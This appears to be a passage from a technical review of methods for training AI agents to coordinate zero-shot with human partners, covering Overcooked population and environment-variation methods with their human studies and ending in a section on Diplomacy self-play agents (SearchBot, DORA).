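Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance to make its partners different, but 32 random starting points can still lead to much the same behaviour. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes maximum-entropy population-based training, which gives the partners an extra reward for variety across the population. Entropy measures how evenly their combined choices are spread. It is zero if every partner would step left in a given position, and higher if half of them would step right. The final agent then trains more often with the partners it struggles with.

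This bonus adds variety in how partners play, but they are all still trained to maximise the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows how this can fail. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onion soup, so the final agent did too. If a person prefers tomatoes and puts some in a pot, the agent adds an onion and ruins the soup.

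The paper's remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives simulated partners preferences of their own. Each partner maximises a hidden reward

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w_j$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The researchers draw the weights at random and train each such partner alongside a teammate that maximises the real score. They then discard partners that cause similar events equally often. The remaining biased partners make up half the population, and maximum-entropy agents make up the other half. The final agent learns to get the highest real score with all of them.

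The paper proves that, for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weak, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes every policy equally good and so satisfies the condition for any behaviour. In practice, the method finds only preferences that designers can express with their list of events, and it doesn't cover people who change their play in response to the agent.

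The hidden-utility agent scored 278 in Distant Tomato with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while agents trained by three other population methods scored between 16 and 23. The training population did not include this partner, but the hidden-utility method was designed to produce partners with this kind of preference.

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them into five groups, one per kitchen. People first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as much as possible. They clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some, which it did 1.41 times per game on average. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340, compared with 325 to 344 for the others, so it lost little by being flexible.

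In two of the original Overcooked kitchens, the agents scored about the same with people. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-utility agent scored higher and passed onions across the counter more often. Its clearest advantage was in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, where it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 for Fictitious Co-Play and 321 for the maximum-entropy agent. The entropy bonus alone therefore made almost no difference there. The hidden-utility agent collected far more soups from the middle pot, which the others mostly ignored. That may have little to do with human preferences, since training with partners that had odd preferences could have led the agent to use parts of the kitchen it would otherwise have neglected.

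### Conventions that clash on purpose

Hidden-utility self-play needs someone to list the relevant events. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead measure variety by how well partners from different pairs play together. They point out that two pairs of cooks can divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A method that rewards different actions counts these as two conventions, even though a cook could switch pairs without causing trouble.

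Their method, CoMeDi, creates conventions one at a time. Each new convention $\pi_n$ should score well with its own copy and badly with the earlier convention it is most compatible with, $\pi^*$. Training maximises

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term prevents a form of cheating. Without it, an agent could put a plate in a strange place at the start of the game and watch the reaction. If its partner picked the plate up, it would know that it was playing with its own copy and would cooperate. Otherwise it would stop working, and the low score would make two nearly identical ways of cooking look incompatible. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake.

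$J_M$ is the score from a procedure called mixed-play. For a random length of time, the players take a mixture of actions from their own convention and the earlier one. The game then switches without warning to ordinary self-play, and only this second part counts toward the score. An agent that gives up when its plate goes unnoticed now risks losing points when it plays with a copy of itself.

The researchers tested this in a small game where two players move along a line of five positions and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. When they trained a second convention without mixed-play and paired it with the first, a player stepped off in 16% of games. With a moderate weight on mixed-play, no player stepped off, and the second convention scored perfectly with a copy of itself.

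The final CoMeDi agent trains by self-play while also learning to imitate how each convention's players act in their own games, rather than learning a best response to its population. In effect, it learns several ways of playing and uses whichever fits the situation.

Twenty-five people played Coordination Ring with CoMeDi and three other agents. Teams with CoMeDi averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play, 2.24 for an agent whose population only had to take different actions, and 2.08 for self-play. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25, slightly less than with CoMeDi (p = .045). Participants also rated CoMeDi best on every survey question. This is good evidence for mixed-play in particular, since the same people played with each agent and removing mixed-play erased most of CoMeDi's advantage over self-play.

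### Partners that the average leaves behind

A best response to a whole population can fail badly with some of its members. Suppose one agent earns 100 points with each of nine partners and none with a tenth, while another earns 85 with all ten. Training for the average score favours the first agent, which averages 90 points to the second's 85, despite its failure with one partner. Li and colleagues call this kind of failure cooperative incompatibility. They found it while training a maximum-entropy population, where the average score kept rising but many agents did better with older partners than with the newest ones.

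Their method, COLE, gives difficult partners more weight and recalculates the weights as the population grows. If $w(i, j)$ is the average score of agents $i$ and $j$ together, a new agent $s$ trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \varphi}\,[w(s, p)] + \alpha\, w(s, s).$$

The distribution $\varphi$ gives a higher probability to partners that cooperate poorly with the rest of the population. The second term rewards the agent for playing well with a copy of itself, so that it also learns to work with an expert. In the example above, if the tenth partner received half the weight, the first agent would average 50 and the second 85.

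To find the weights, COLE pairs all the agents with each other and uses the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing credit within a team, to work out how much each contributes to the scores of different groups. Partners that training has rarely used get a bonus, so the new agent doesn't always practise with the same few difficult ones. The new agent then joins the population and the process repeats.

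Li and colleagues recruited 130 people. Each played with two agents in all five original kitchens, rated the teamwork after every game and compared the agents at the end. Participants preferred COLE on a range of these ratings. The score gains the researchers emphasise come from tests with unfamiliar agents and a human proxy, so the study shows more clearly that people prefer COLE than that they score higher with it. The weighting could also backfire, since a partner may be hard to work with only because it plays badly in a way no person would.

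### Partners from a generative model

All these populations contain a limited number of partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a model that can produce new ones. Their method is called GAMMA. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each recorded game $\tau$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder uses $z$ to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

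$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard normal distribution, so that a value drawn at random from it should produce a sensible partner. If one value of $z$ gives a cook who passes onions over the counter and another gives a cook who carries them around it, values in between may give a cook who does some of each. In each training game, the agent plays with a partner generated from a newly drawn $z$.

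The recorded games can come from a simulated population, from people, or from both. To use both, the researchers train the model on games between maximum-entropy agents, then adjust it with a small number of human games. They encode the human games, take the average $z$, and draw new partners from near that average, a method they call human-adaptive sampling.

Eighty people from Prolific played one-minute games with nine types of agent in Counter Circuit and in Multi-strategy Counter, a new version with both onions and tomatoes. The table shows the average scores.

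| Agent | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Maximum-entropy population with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| PPO_BC | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| PPO_BC with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA with human-adaptive sampling | 91.1 | 93.1 |

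GAMMA raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons with the same source of data, though the gain for the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. The exception was PPO_BC in the harder kitchen, which did slightly worse with GAMMA, but not significantly. Liang and colleagues state that human-adaptive sampling beat the strongest baselines by 60% and 43%, but the scores in the table give margins of only 20% and 9%, and the second is not significant. Some of their p-values are implausibly small for 80 people (the smallest is about $10^{-113}$), probably because the tests treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent.

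PPO_BC beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. But Liang and colleagues built the Fictitious Co-Play population from eight self-play agents instead of 32, and their human models had more recordings to learn from. The kitchens and networks also differed between the two studies. Neither result therefore settles whether simulated partners or human recordings are better in general. The strongest agent in Liang and colleagues' study used both.

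CoMeDi's low score with tomatoes shows a weakness in mixed-play. If one cook adds onions and the other adds tomatoes, they can ruin a soup. Self-play that starts from such a position scores badly even when the agents genuinely cooperate. Liang and colleagues explain that CoMeDi therefore did not include both kinds of cook in its population and never learned to use tomatoes. GAMMA could not supply the missing strategy because its model had not been trained on any examples of it.

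### How much human behaviour the partners cover

These methods assume that people will behave at least somewhat like the simulated partners. The Multi-strategy Counter results give some reason to doubt this, because an agent trained with a model of a few dozen human games outscored agents trained with any of the three original populations. The human games probably included behavior that the simulated partners lacked.

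Sarkar and colleagues looked at this more directly by training a classifier to match game situations to CoMeDi's eight conventions. They applied it to 5,000 situations from the agent's games with people in Coordination Ring. Only 2,349 of them matched one convention with a probability above 50%. Half of those matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Twenty of the 25 people followed that convention more than any other, three mostly followed the eighth, and two mostly followed the third.

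So people did differ, and the extra conventions captured some of the differences. But more than half of the situations had no clear match, and three of the eight conventions hardly appeared. The agent may also have influenced the result, because people who are trying to score tend to go along with the way their partner already plays.

Liang and colleagues mapped the encoded games, and partners from GAMMA cover a larger area of the map than the original simulated partners do. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GAMMA's own encoder determines where games fall on the map, and training pushes the encoder's values of $z$ towards the same distribution that the method later draws partners from. Generated partners would therefore fill much of the map whether or not they resembled people.

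*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) compared simulated partners with people in a different game. Two players land a spacecraft together, one using the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners try to maximise the same score as everyone else, but with human-like limits on perception and reaction. On average, each partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before its next action. It also fails to notice small changes in speed and tilt. The exact limits vary between partners, and this variation is meant to replace the variety that other methods get from checkpoints or artificial rewards.

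Twenty people who were new to the game each played ten rounds alone, as did 45 constrained agents and 45 agents without these limits. The researchers compared them on 22 measures, such as how long each key press lasted, and combined the results into the energy distance

$$\mathcal{E}(X, Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X - Y| - \mathbb{E}|X - X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y - Y'|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two random players from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the other. The first term measures how far apart the groups are, and the other two subtract the differences within each group. If the groups play identically, the distance is zero.

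The distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for the unconstrained ones. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart, with 95% of values between 0.57 and 3.03. The constraints therefore made the agents more like people, but still easy to tell apart from them.

The constrained agents matched people best on how long they pressed the side thrusters, where the two distributions overlapped by 73%. The unconstrained agents had no overlap with people on this measure. People held the main engine key for 562 milliseconds on average, and the constrained agents held it for 353. People also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds compared with 49. On some measures, the limits made the agents less like people. People and the unconstrained agents both left all the controls alone 45% of the time, but the constrained agents did so only 31% of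 the time.

The lack of variation is a problem because the method is supposed to prepare an agent for many kinds of people. The pilot was also small, its participants came from the researchers' own department and its colleagues, and it recorded people playing alone. It compared the constrained agents only with unconstrained ones, so it does not show whether the constrained agents cover human behaviour better than a Fictitious Co-Play population, which includes beginners.

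Simmons and colleagues then trained agents with the constrained partners and tested them in cross-play. These agents averaged 203 points with new constrained partners and 267 with partners from three other training methods. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored higher with new partners of their own kind, averaging 280 points, than with partners from the other methods, where they averaged 233. But every agent found the constrained partners the hardest to work with, so agents trained with them could more easily score higher with other kinds of partner. When both types of agent played with the same 30 partners from methods that neither had trained with, their scores did not differ significantly.

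As of October 2026, Simmons and colleagues had not tested these agents with people. They plan a study in which 100 participants will play alone and with agents from each of the four training methods. They will check whether the methods rank in the same order as in cross-play.

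## Training across many environments and adapting during play

Population methods vary the partner, so they need many extra agents for every new kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried varying the kitchen instead. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains a single agent by self-play but generates a new kitchen for each game. If $m$ is a kitchen drawn from the set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible kitchens and $J_m$ is the average score there, the agent aims for

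$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\, J_m(\pi, \pi).$$

The same policy fills both places in $J_m$, so the agent never practises with a stranger.

An agent that always trains in one kitchen can learn a fixed routine, such as moving to the third cell from the left and interacting. That routine fails when the pots move, so a CEC agent, which trains across many kitchens, has to learn how to find a pot and use it. It also encounters a much wider range of situations in training, which Gessler and colleagues found to matter a great deal in Overcooked.

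Some habits work in any kitchen, though, such as walking clockwise round every loop. Other-play discourages shared habits by showing each player a different relabelling of the game, but in CEC both copies of the agent see the same kitchen and can base a convention on anything in it.

### Self-play in generated kitchens

Jha and colleagues first used a small game in which two players start on opposite sides of an open grid. The players earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares, and they lose 1 point every step. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players. Some self-play pairs learn that the red player goes up and the blue player goes down, and others learn the reverse, so agents from different pairs often head for the same square.

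The CEC agents trained with random starting points and random squares. In the fixed version, which they had not trained on, they scored 0.931 with new partners, while an agent that responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955. Random positions probably help because they usually leave each player nearer to one of the squares, which gives both players the same reason to divide the squares in a particular way. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better than self-play agents with new partners in the fixed version, but failed when the squares moved.

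CEC scored much lower when the game offered more equally good choices. In another version, the players could score on either two green squares or two pink ones, which makes four workable arrangements. CEC agents scored 0.404 with new partners in the fixed layout of this version, less than half their earlier score, though Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight. The population method scored 0.251 and self-play scored 0.083.

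The Overcooked kitchen generator keeps only the walls of one of the five original kitchens. It adds an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving area where the cooks can reach them, then a second set wherever there is room. It also chooses the cooks' starting positions and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees, so it can produce about $10^{17}$ different kitchens in total. The researchers excluded the five originals from training and used them for testing, but the test kitchens' walls had already appeared in training.

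CEC agents averaged higher cross-play scores over those five kitchens than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in each one. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored nothing in 100 other generated kitchens. These included agents trained by E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner takes some random actions and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people through Prolific, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. Each person played rounds of 200 timesteps with different types of agent. CEC outscored Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001) but scored lower than E3T. The E3T agents had the advantage of having trained in the kitchen they were playing in. This cannot fully explain the difference, because CEC agents with 100 million extra steps of training in that kitchen also scored lower than E3T.

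People liked the CEC agents better than their scores would suggest. They rated them the most adaptable, the most consistent and the least frustrating, and rated the agents with extra training significantly better than E3T (p < .01). CEC agents also collided with people least often. The researchers saw them move out of the way even when this lost them points, and think that avoiding collisions is a general habit that helps in almost any kitchen.

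### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

Zhang and colleagues also tested CEC in a foraging game, where it worked less well. Two players move around a grid with two goals and score only if both reach the same goal and stay there. CEC agents handled new goal positions with a familiar partner but scored lower with a partner from another training run. Moving the goals gives the players no basis for choosing between them, so each run can settle on its own rule.

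The researchers also found that agents trained across many kitchens had different conventions. In one situation in Coordination Ring, with a cook holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some agents preferred to go up and circle clockwise, while others preferred to go right and circle anticlockwise. Carroll and colleagues had seen self-play agents stick to one direction in this kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much eight separately trained agents differed by putting them in the same recorded situations and calculating

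$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_j^{s}\,\|\,\bar\pi^{s}\big).$$

Here $\pi_j^{s}$ gives agent $j$'s action probabilities in situation $s$, $\bar\pi^{s}$ is the average over all $N$ agents, and KL measures how far the first is from the second. The score is zero if every agent has the same probabilities, and high if each agent is sure what to do but they disagree. In Coordination Ring, agents trained across many kitchens scored 0.245, while ordinary self-play agents trained only there scored 0.384. But the averages over all five kitchens were almost equal, at 0.299 and 0.309. Varying the kitchen made the agents more alike in some kitchens but barely more alike overall. Not all of these differences would cause trouble between partners, since two cooks can act differently and still work well together.

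Their response was to vary both the kitchen and the partner, in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). In the first stage, they train several agents separately by CEC and save early, middle and late versions of each. In the second, they freeze these versions and train a new agent with them across generated kitchens. With $\mathcal{P}$ as the partner population, the new agent learns to maximise

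$$J_{\text{CECP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \hat\pi \sim \mathcal{P}}\; J_m(\pi, \hat\pi).$$

Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied kitchens with the unpredictable partners of E3T, and the score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the combination needed a larger network and longer training. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the agent an additional task, which is to predict the next state of the game. An encoder $q_\phi$ summarises everything the agent has observed so far, $\tau_{0:t}$, and a second network $p_\theta$ uses this summary and the agent's own action $a_t$ to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$. The prediction loss is

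$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid q_\phi(\tau_{0:t}), a_t)\big],$$

and training maximises $J_{\text{CECP}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. The agent knows its own action, so the main thing it has to work out is what its partner will do. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, a correct prediction shows the partner's hands empty and one more onion in the pot.

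Seventy-three people recruited through Prolific played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each played one 200-timestep game with each of six types of agent, in random order. People scored significantly higher with CECP than with CEC, Fictitious Co-Play or the other three methods. They also rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in Jha and colleagues' study, so it's unclear whether CECP or E3T does better.

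The study also does not separate the effects of the two changes from CEC, since CECP adds both a partner population and the prediction task. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores throughout training, but the researchers did not test that version with people. CECP also used far more training in total, because every partner needed as many steps as the final agent.

The agent seems to use its observations mainly to judge its partner's skill. A simple classifier could tell from the encoder's summary whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same classifier could not do this with a CEC agent's internal state. In one situation, the agent was holding an onion, the nearest pot contained one, and a pot farther away contained two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually used the nearest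 pot, apparently counting on its partner to bring the last onion. With a beginner, it more often walked to the other pot and completed a soup there.

The classifier's estimates for human players loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the summary captures general skill more than what a partner intends to do next. An agent can therefore recognise a beginner without knowing which way they will go around the kitchen.

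### Partners that avoid certain situations

Generating kitchens requires control over the game itself. With State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), Kang and colleagues change only the rewards. They pick states from recorded play and penalise a simulated partner for entering them, as if the kitchen had an obstacle there. If the game's reward is $R$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ is the set of blocked states, the partner's reward is

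$$\tilde R = R - \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} \in \tilde{\mathcal{S}}],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the new state is blocked and 0 otherwise. In practice, the penalty also applies near a blocked state and grows as the partner approaches it. A partner that normally carries onions along the bottom of the kitchen may then learn to take them round the top.

The partner sees which states are blocked and learns to play well despite the blocks. The main agent cannot see the blocks and receives the normal reward. It plays half its training games with such partners and half with a copy of itself. Kang and colleagues describe the blocked versions as virtual environments, but for the main agent the kitchen stays the same and the partner varies.

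Some states are unsuitable for blocking. A partner that avoids picking up plates can't serve soup, and the agent would learn little from it. The method therefore estimates how much blocking a state $\tilde s$ lowers the score that a pair can expect at the start of the game. Calling this loss $\Delta V(\tilde s)$, it chooses states with probability

$$P(\tilde s) \propto e^{-\beta\, \Delta V(\tilde s)}.$$

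$\beta$ starts at zero, so every state is equally likely. As $\beta$ rises to 1, the method increasingly avoids states that the task depends on.

Kang and colleagues compared the average scores of separately trained agents in the five original kitchens:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | CEC | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |
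| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |

In Counter Circuit, the SBC agent's score fell from 168 to 38 when it trained without the blocked partners, and to 69 when it trained only with them and not with a copy of itself. SBC's lead over the other methods may be somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the penalty strength and number of blocked states for each kitchen after comparing results there.

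Fictitious Co-Play beat CEC in four of these five kitchens, whereas Jha and colleagues had found CEC ahead on average. Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps, while Kang and colleagues trained CEC for 3 billion and Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million. Kang and colleagues also list only five base kitchens for CEC, so it is unclear how varied its training was. It is too early to conclude from either study that varying the kitchen works better or worse than varying the partner.

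In an unusually broad study with people, forty participants each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven methods in all five kitchens. SBC had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. It averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, modestly ahead of the next best method, E3T, at 2.6. Self-play averaged 1.2. SBC borrows E3T's random actions and its prediction of the partner's next move, which may explain part of its success with people. SBC needs a separate agent for each kitchen. Training all five took about 12 hours in total, compared with 44 for a single CEC agent that can play in any of them.

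### Identifying the partner's strategy during a game

CECP agents learn what to remember about a partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a method called TALENTS, in which the agent explicitly estimates which strategy from a list its partner is using and plays the response it has learned for that strategy.

To make the list, the researchers record games between simulated agents and encode them with a variational autoencoder, as GAMMA does. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the codes $z$ into clusters, each representing one strategy. It found 11 clusters in one kitchen. During training, the decoder generates a partner from one of the clusters. The agent is given that partner's cluster, so it can learn which actions to favour with that kind of partner.

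With a stranger, the agent has to infer the cluster. It gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$, starting at $1/K$. After seeing the partner take action $a$ in situation $o$, it updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p(a \mid z_c, o)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, \tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The first step raises the weight of clusters that predicted the action well, and $\eta$ controls how quickly. The second takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all the clusters. The agent then acts as if its partner belonged to the cluster with the most weight.

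The second step matters when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, and every action the partner takes is four times as likely under the first as under the second. With $\eta = 1$ and no sharing, ten such actions make the first cluster about a million times as heavy as the second. If the partner then switches to the second strategy, it takes eleven actions for the second cluster to become the heavier one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight of the first cluster levels off at about 93%, and the second cluster overtakes it after two actions from the new strategy. The drawback is that a couple of atypical actions can also put the wrong cluster ahead.

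The researchers checked this by swapping one simulated partner for another halfway through a game. A version of the agent without sharing did not update its estimate and scored less in the second half.

The study with people used a harder form of Overcooked with two recipes, order timers and bonuses for quick deliveries. Each of the 119 participants was assigned one of three kitchens and played a four-minute game with each of three agents: TALENTS, GAMMA and a plain best response to the same partner population. TALENTS teams scored significantly higher than both of the others (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). People also rated TALENTS above the plain best response for fluency and trust. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in the reported tests imply that the score analysis covered roughly 85 people and the ratings analysis just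 over 60.

A four-minute game gives an agent much longer to learn about its partner than the 40 to 60 seconds in most other studies. But TALENTS differs from GAMMA in how it trains as well as in how it adapts, and the version without sharing played only with simulated partners, so we can't attribute the higher scores with people to adaptation alone. With simulated partners, the method also did worse than the plain best response in a kitchen with strictly divided jobs. The researchers think it trained too much with unskilled partners, who gave it few chances to finish a soup.

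### Learning from earlier games

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to work out a good response from recordings of a partner's earlier games, without using a list of strategies. This is in-context learning, in which a network adapts its behaviour to the examples it receives while its internal settings stay fixed.

The training data come from simulated partners with hidden preferences, like those in hidden-utility self-play. Each has a teammate that has learned a best response to it. The transformer $M_\theta$ receives recordings $C$ of the two playing together and a situation $s$ from elsewhere in the data. It learns to predict the action $\hat a$ that the teammate would take there, by minimising

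$$-\log M_\theta(\hat a \mid s, C).$$

Because $s$ doesn't follow on from the recordings, to succeed the transformer has to extract information about the partner that also applies in other situations, rather than simply continue the recordings.

CooT starts with no recordings of a new partner. After each game it adds the latest recording and drops the oldest, so most of its adaptation happens between games. This suits people who work together repeatedly but helps little in a first game. Wang and colleagues report that CooT did better than population methods and other adaptive agents with unfamiliar simulated partners, both in Overcooked and in a football game with three attackers. In their evaluation, human participants preferred it as a collaborator and found it more adaptive and reliable.

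### When both players adapt

While an agent is learning how a person plays, the person is also learning how the agent plays. Suppose the agent decides that its partner prefers the bottom pot, so the agent uses the top one. The person may then use the bottom pot because it's free. This makes the agent's estimate look correct, even if the person would have chosen the top pot with any other partner.

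If both players change course, they can also keep missing each other. Imagine two cooks who meet head-on in a narrow loop. After each collision, the agent turns round with probability $p$ and the person with probability $q$. They end up walking in the same direction if exactly one of them turns, which happens with probability

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = q + p(1-2q).$$

The agent does best to turn every time if the person turns less than half the time, and to keep going if the person turns more often than that. If both always turn, they never stop colliding. The agent therefore has to learn how the person reacts to it, which it cannot infer from the person's preferred direction alone.

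Most of these training methods give the agent little practice with that problem. In TALENTS, a simulated partner responds to what is happening in the kitchen but keeps the same strategy for the whole game. In the test where the partner changed, the switch came at a fixed time regardless of what the agent had done, though a person may switch strategies because the agent has just moved to the other pot.

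The method's mathematical guarantee has the same gap. It limits how much worse the agent's predictions of the partner's actions can be than those of the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight. It covers only the actions the partner actually took, and the partner might have acted differently if the agent had. The guarantee also applies only to predictions, and better predictions do not necessarily lead to more soups.

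CEC comes closer to training agents to adapt to each other. Its network has a memory, so two copies can respond to each other's behaviour during a training game. Jha and colleagues found that agents without a memory failed to learn or adapt. But the two copies share one policy, so each can learn to rely on the other adjusting in a matching way, while a person may adjust more slowly or not at all.

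Even successful adaptation can lower the score. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents sometimes earned less than E3T agents because the CEC agents went along with people who were playing badly. Adapting makes sense if the person will keep taking a poor route, but if the person is still learning, the team might do better with an agent that keeps to a good route long enough for the person to learn it.

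## Diplomacy: self-play among rivals who must also cooperate

Unlike Overcooked and Hanabi, where all the players want the same thing, Diplomacy has seven players dividing a fixed total score, so whatever one gains, the others together lose. But players can gain very little without help from their rivals, so self-play agents can have the same trouble with conventions as they do in cooperative games, even though the fixed total makes self-play look safe.

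### Why rivals need each other

Because support decides most contests, two neighbours who attack together can both gain even though the total score is fixed. Suppose France, Germany and England each expect 15% of the final score. If France and Germany overrun England, they might end up with 20% each and England with 5%.

The fixed total also doesn't preserve the minimax guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in a two-player game. Take a Nash equilibrium $\pi$ among seven players whose scores add up to 1, and suppose player $j$ switches to another policy $\pi_j'$. Player $j$ cannot gain by this, so the other six cannot lose in total:

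$$\sum_{i \neq j} U_i(\pi_j', \pi_{-j}) = 1 - U_j(\pi_j', \pi_{-j}) \;\ge\; 1 - U_j(\pi) = \sum_{i \neq j} U_i(\pi).$$

When one player departs from an equilibrium in a constant-sum game, the other players' combined score can't fall. With two players, that combined score is just the agent's own, so the agent is safe. With seven, it includes six players' scores, and the agent's can fall while another player's rises. If Russia carelessly leaves a border open, Turkey may take the Russian centres and then be strong enough to overrun Austria, which did nothing wrong. If two players change their policies together, even the combined score of the others can fall, because both of them may gain at the others' expense.

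Players who want to cooperate must also choose matching orders. Suppose England has a single unit in Belgium, and France and Germany each have one next to it. Each can attack Belgium or support the other's attack:

| | Germany attacks | Germany supports France |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | Nobody gets in | France takes Belgium |
| France supports Germany | Germany takes Belgium | Nobody attacks |

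If France and Germany both gain from driving England out, the one-turn game has two equilibria, one in which France attacks and one in which Germany does. Each player prefers a different equilibrium, but both prefer either one to a mismatch, as with the couple choosing between opera and football. Players can't discuss their moves in no-press Diplomacy, so they have to rely on a shared expectation about who attacks in such a position.

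### SearchBot: equilibrium search with human expectations

*No-press* agents that did well with people learned these expectations from human games. SearchBot, the agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, starts from a "blueprint" network trained to imitate players with above-average ratings in a collection of 46,148 online games.

On each turn, SearchBot considers only the sets of orders that the blueprint rates most probable for each player, usually five for each unit the player has. It simulates later turns by assuming that everyone follows the blueprint. It then looks for an equilibrium of this one-turn game and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium.

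The program finds the equilibrium with an algorithm called regret matching, playing the one-turn game against itself hundreds or thousands of times. After each round, it calculates how much better each player would have done with each alternative and adds this to a running total called the regret. In the next round, each player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to that regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, but with seven players, regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play where no player would gain by committing to a single action in advance.

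In practice, the search came close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-turn game. The researchers also checked whether separate searches reached compatible equilibria, and found that they did. Every search started from the same human-like candidate orders and used the same predictions of human-like play afterwards, which makes this result less surprising.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net and averaged 26.6% of the score, compared with 14.3% for an average player. It ranked 17th of 901 players on the site's rating list. The researchers also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses by playing alone against six copies of an agent. The two players averaged 22.5% against the blueprint, but only 5.7% against SearchBot.

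### DORA: learning without human games

Bakhtin and colleagues trained their agent, DORA, without human data. It begins with randomly initialised networks and learns entirely by self-play. Like SearchBot, it searches for an equilibrium on every turn, but it also learns from the result.

DORA has one network that estimates the value of a position and another that proposes orders. On each turn of a training game, the second network suggests a small set of candidates for each player, and regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium $\sigma$ among them. If $f(s, a)$ is the position that results when the players choose joint action $a$ in position $s$, the value estimate moves towards what the players can expect at that equilibrium:

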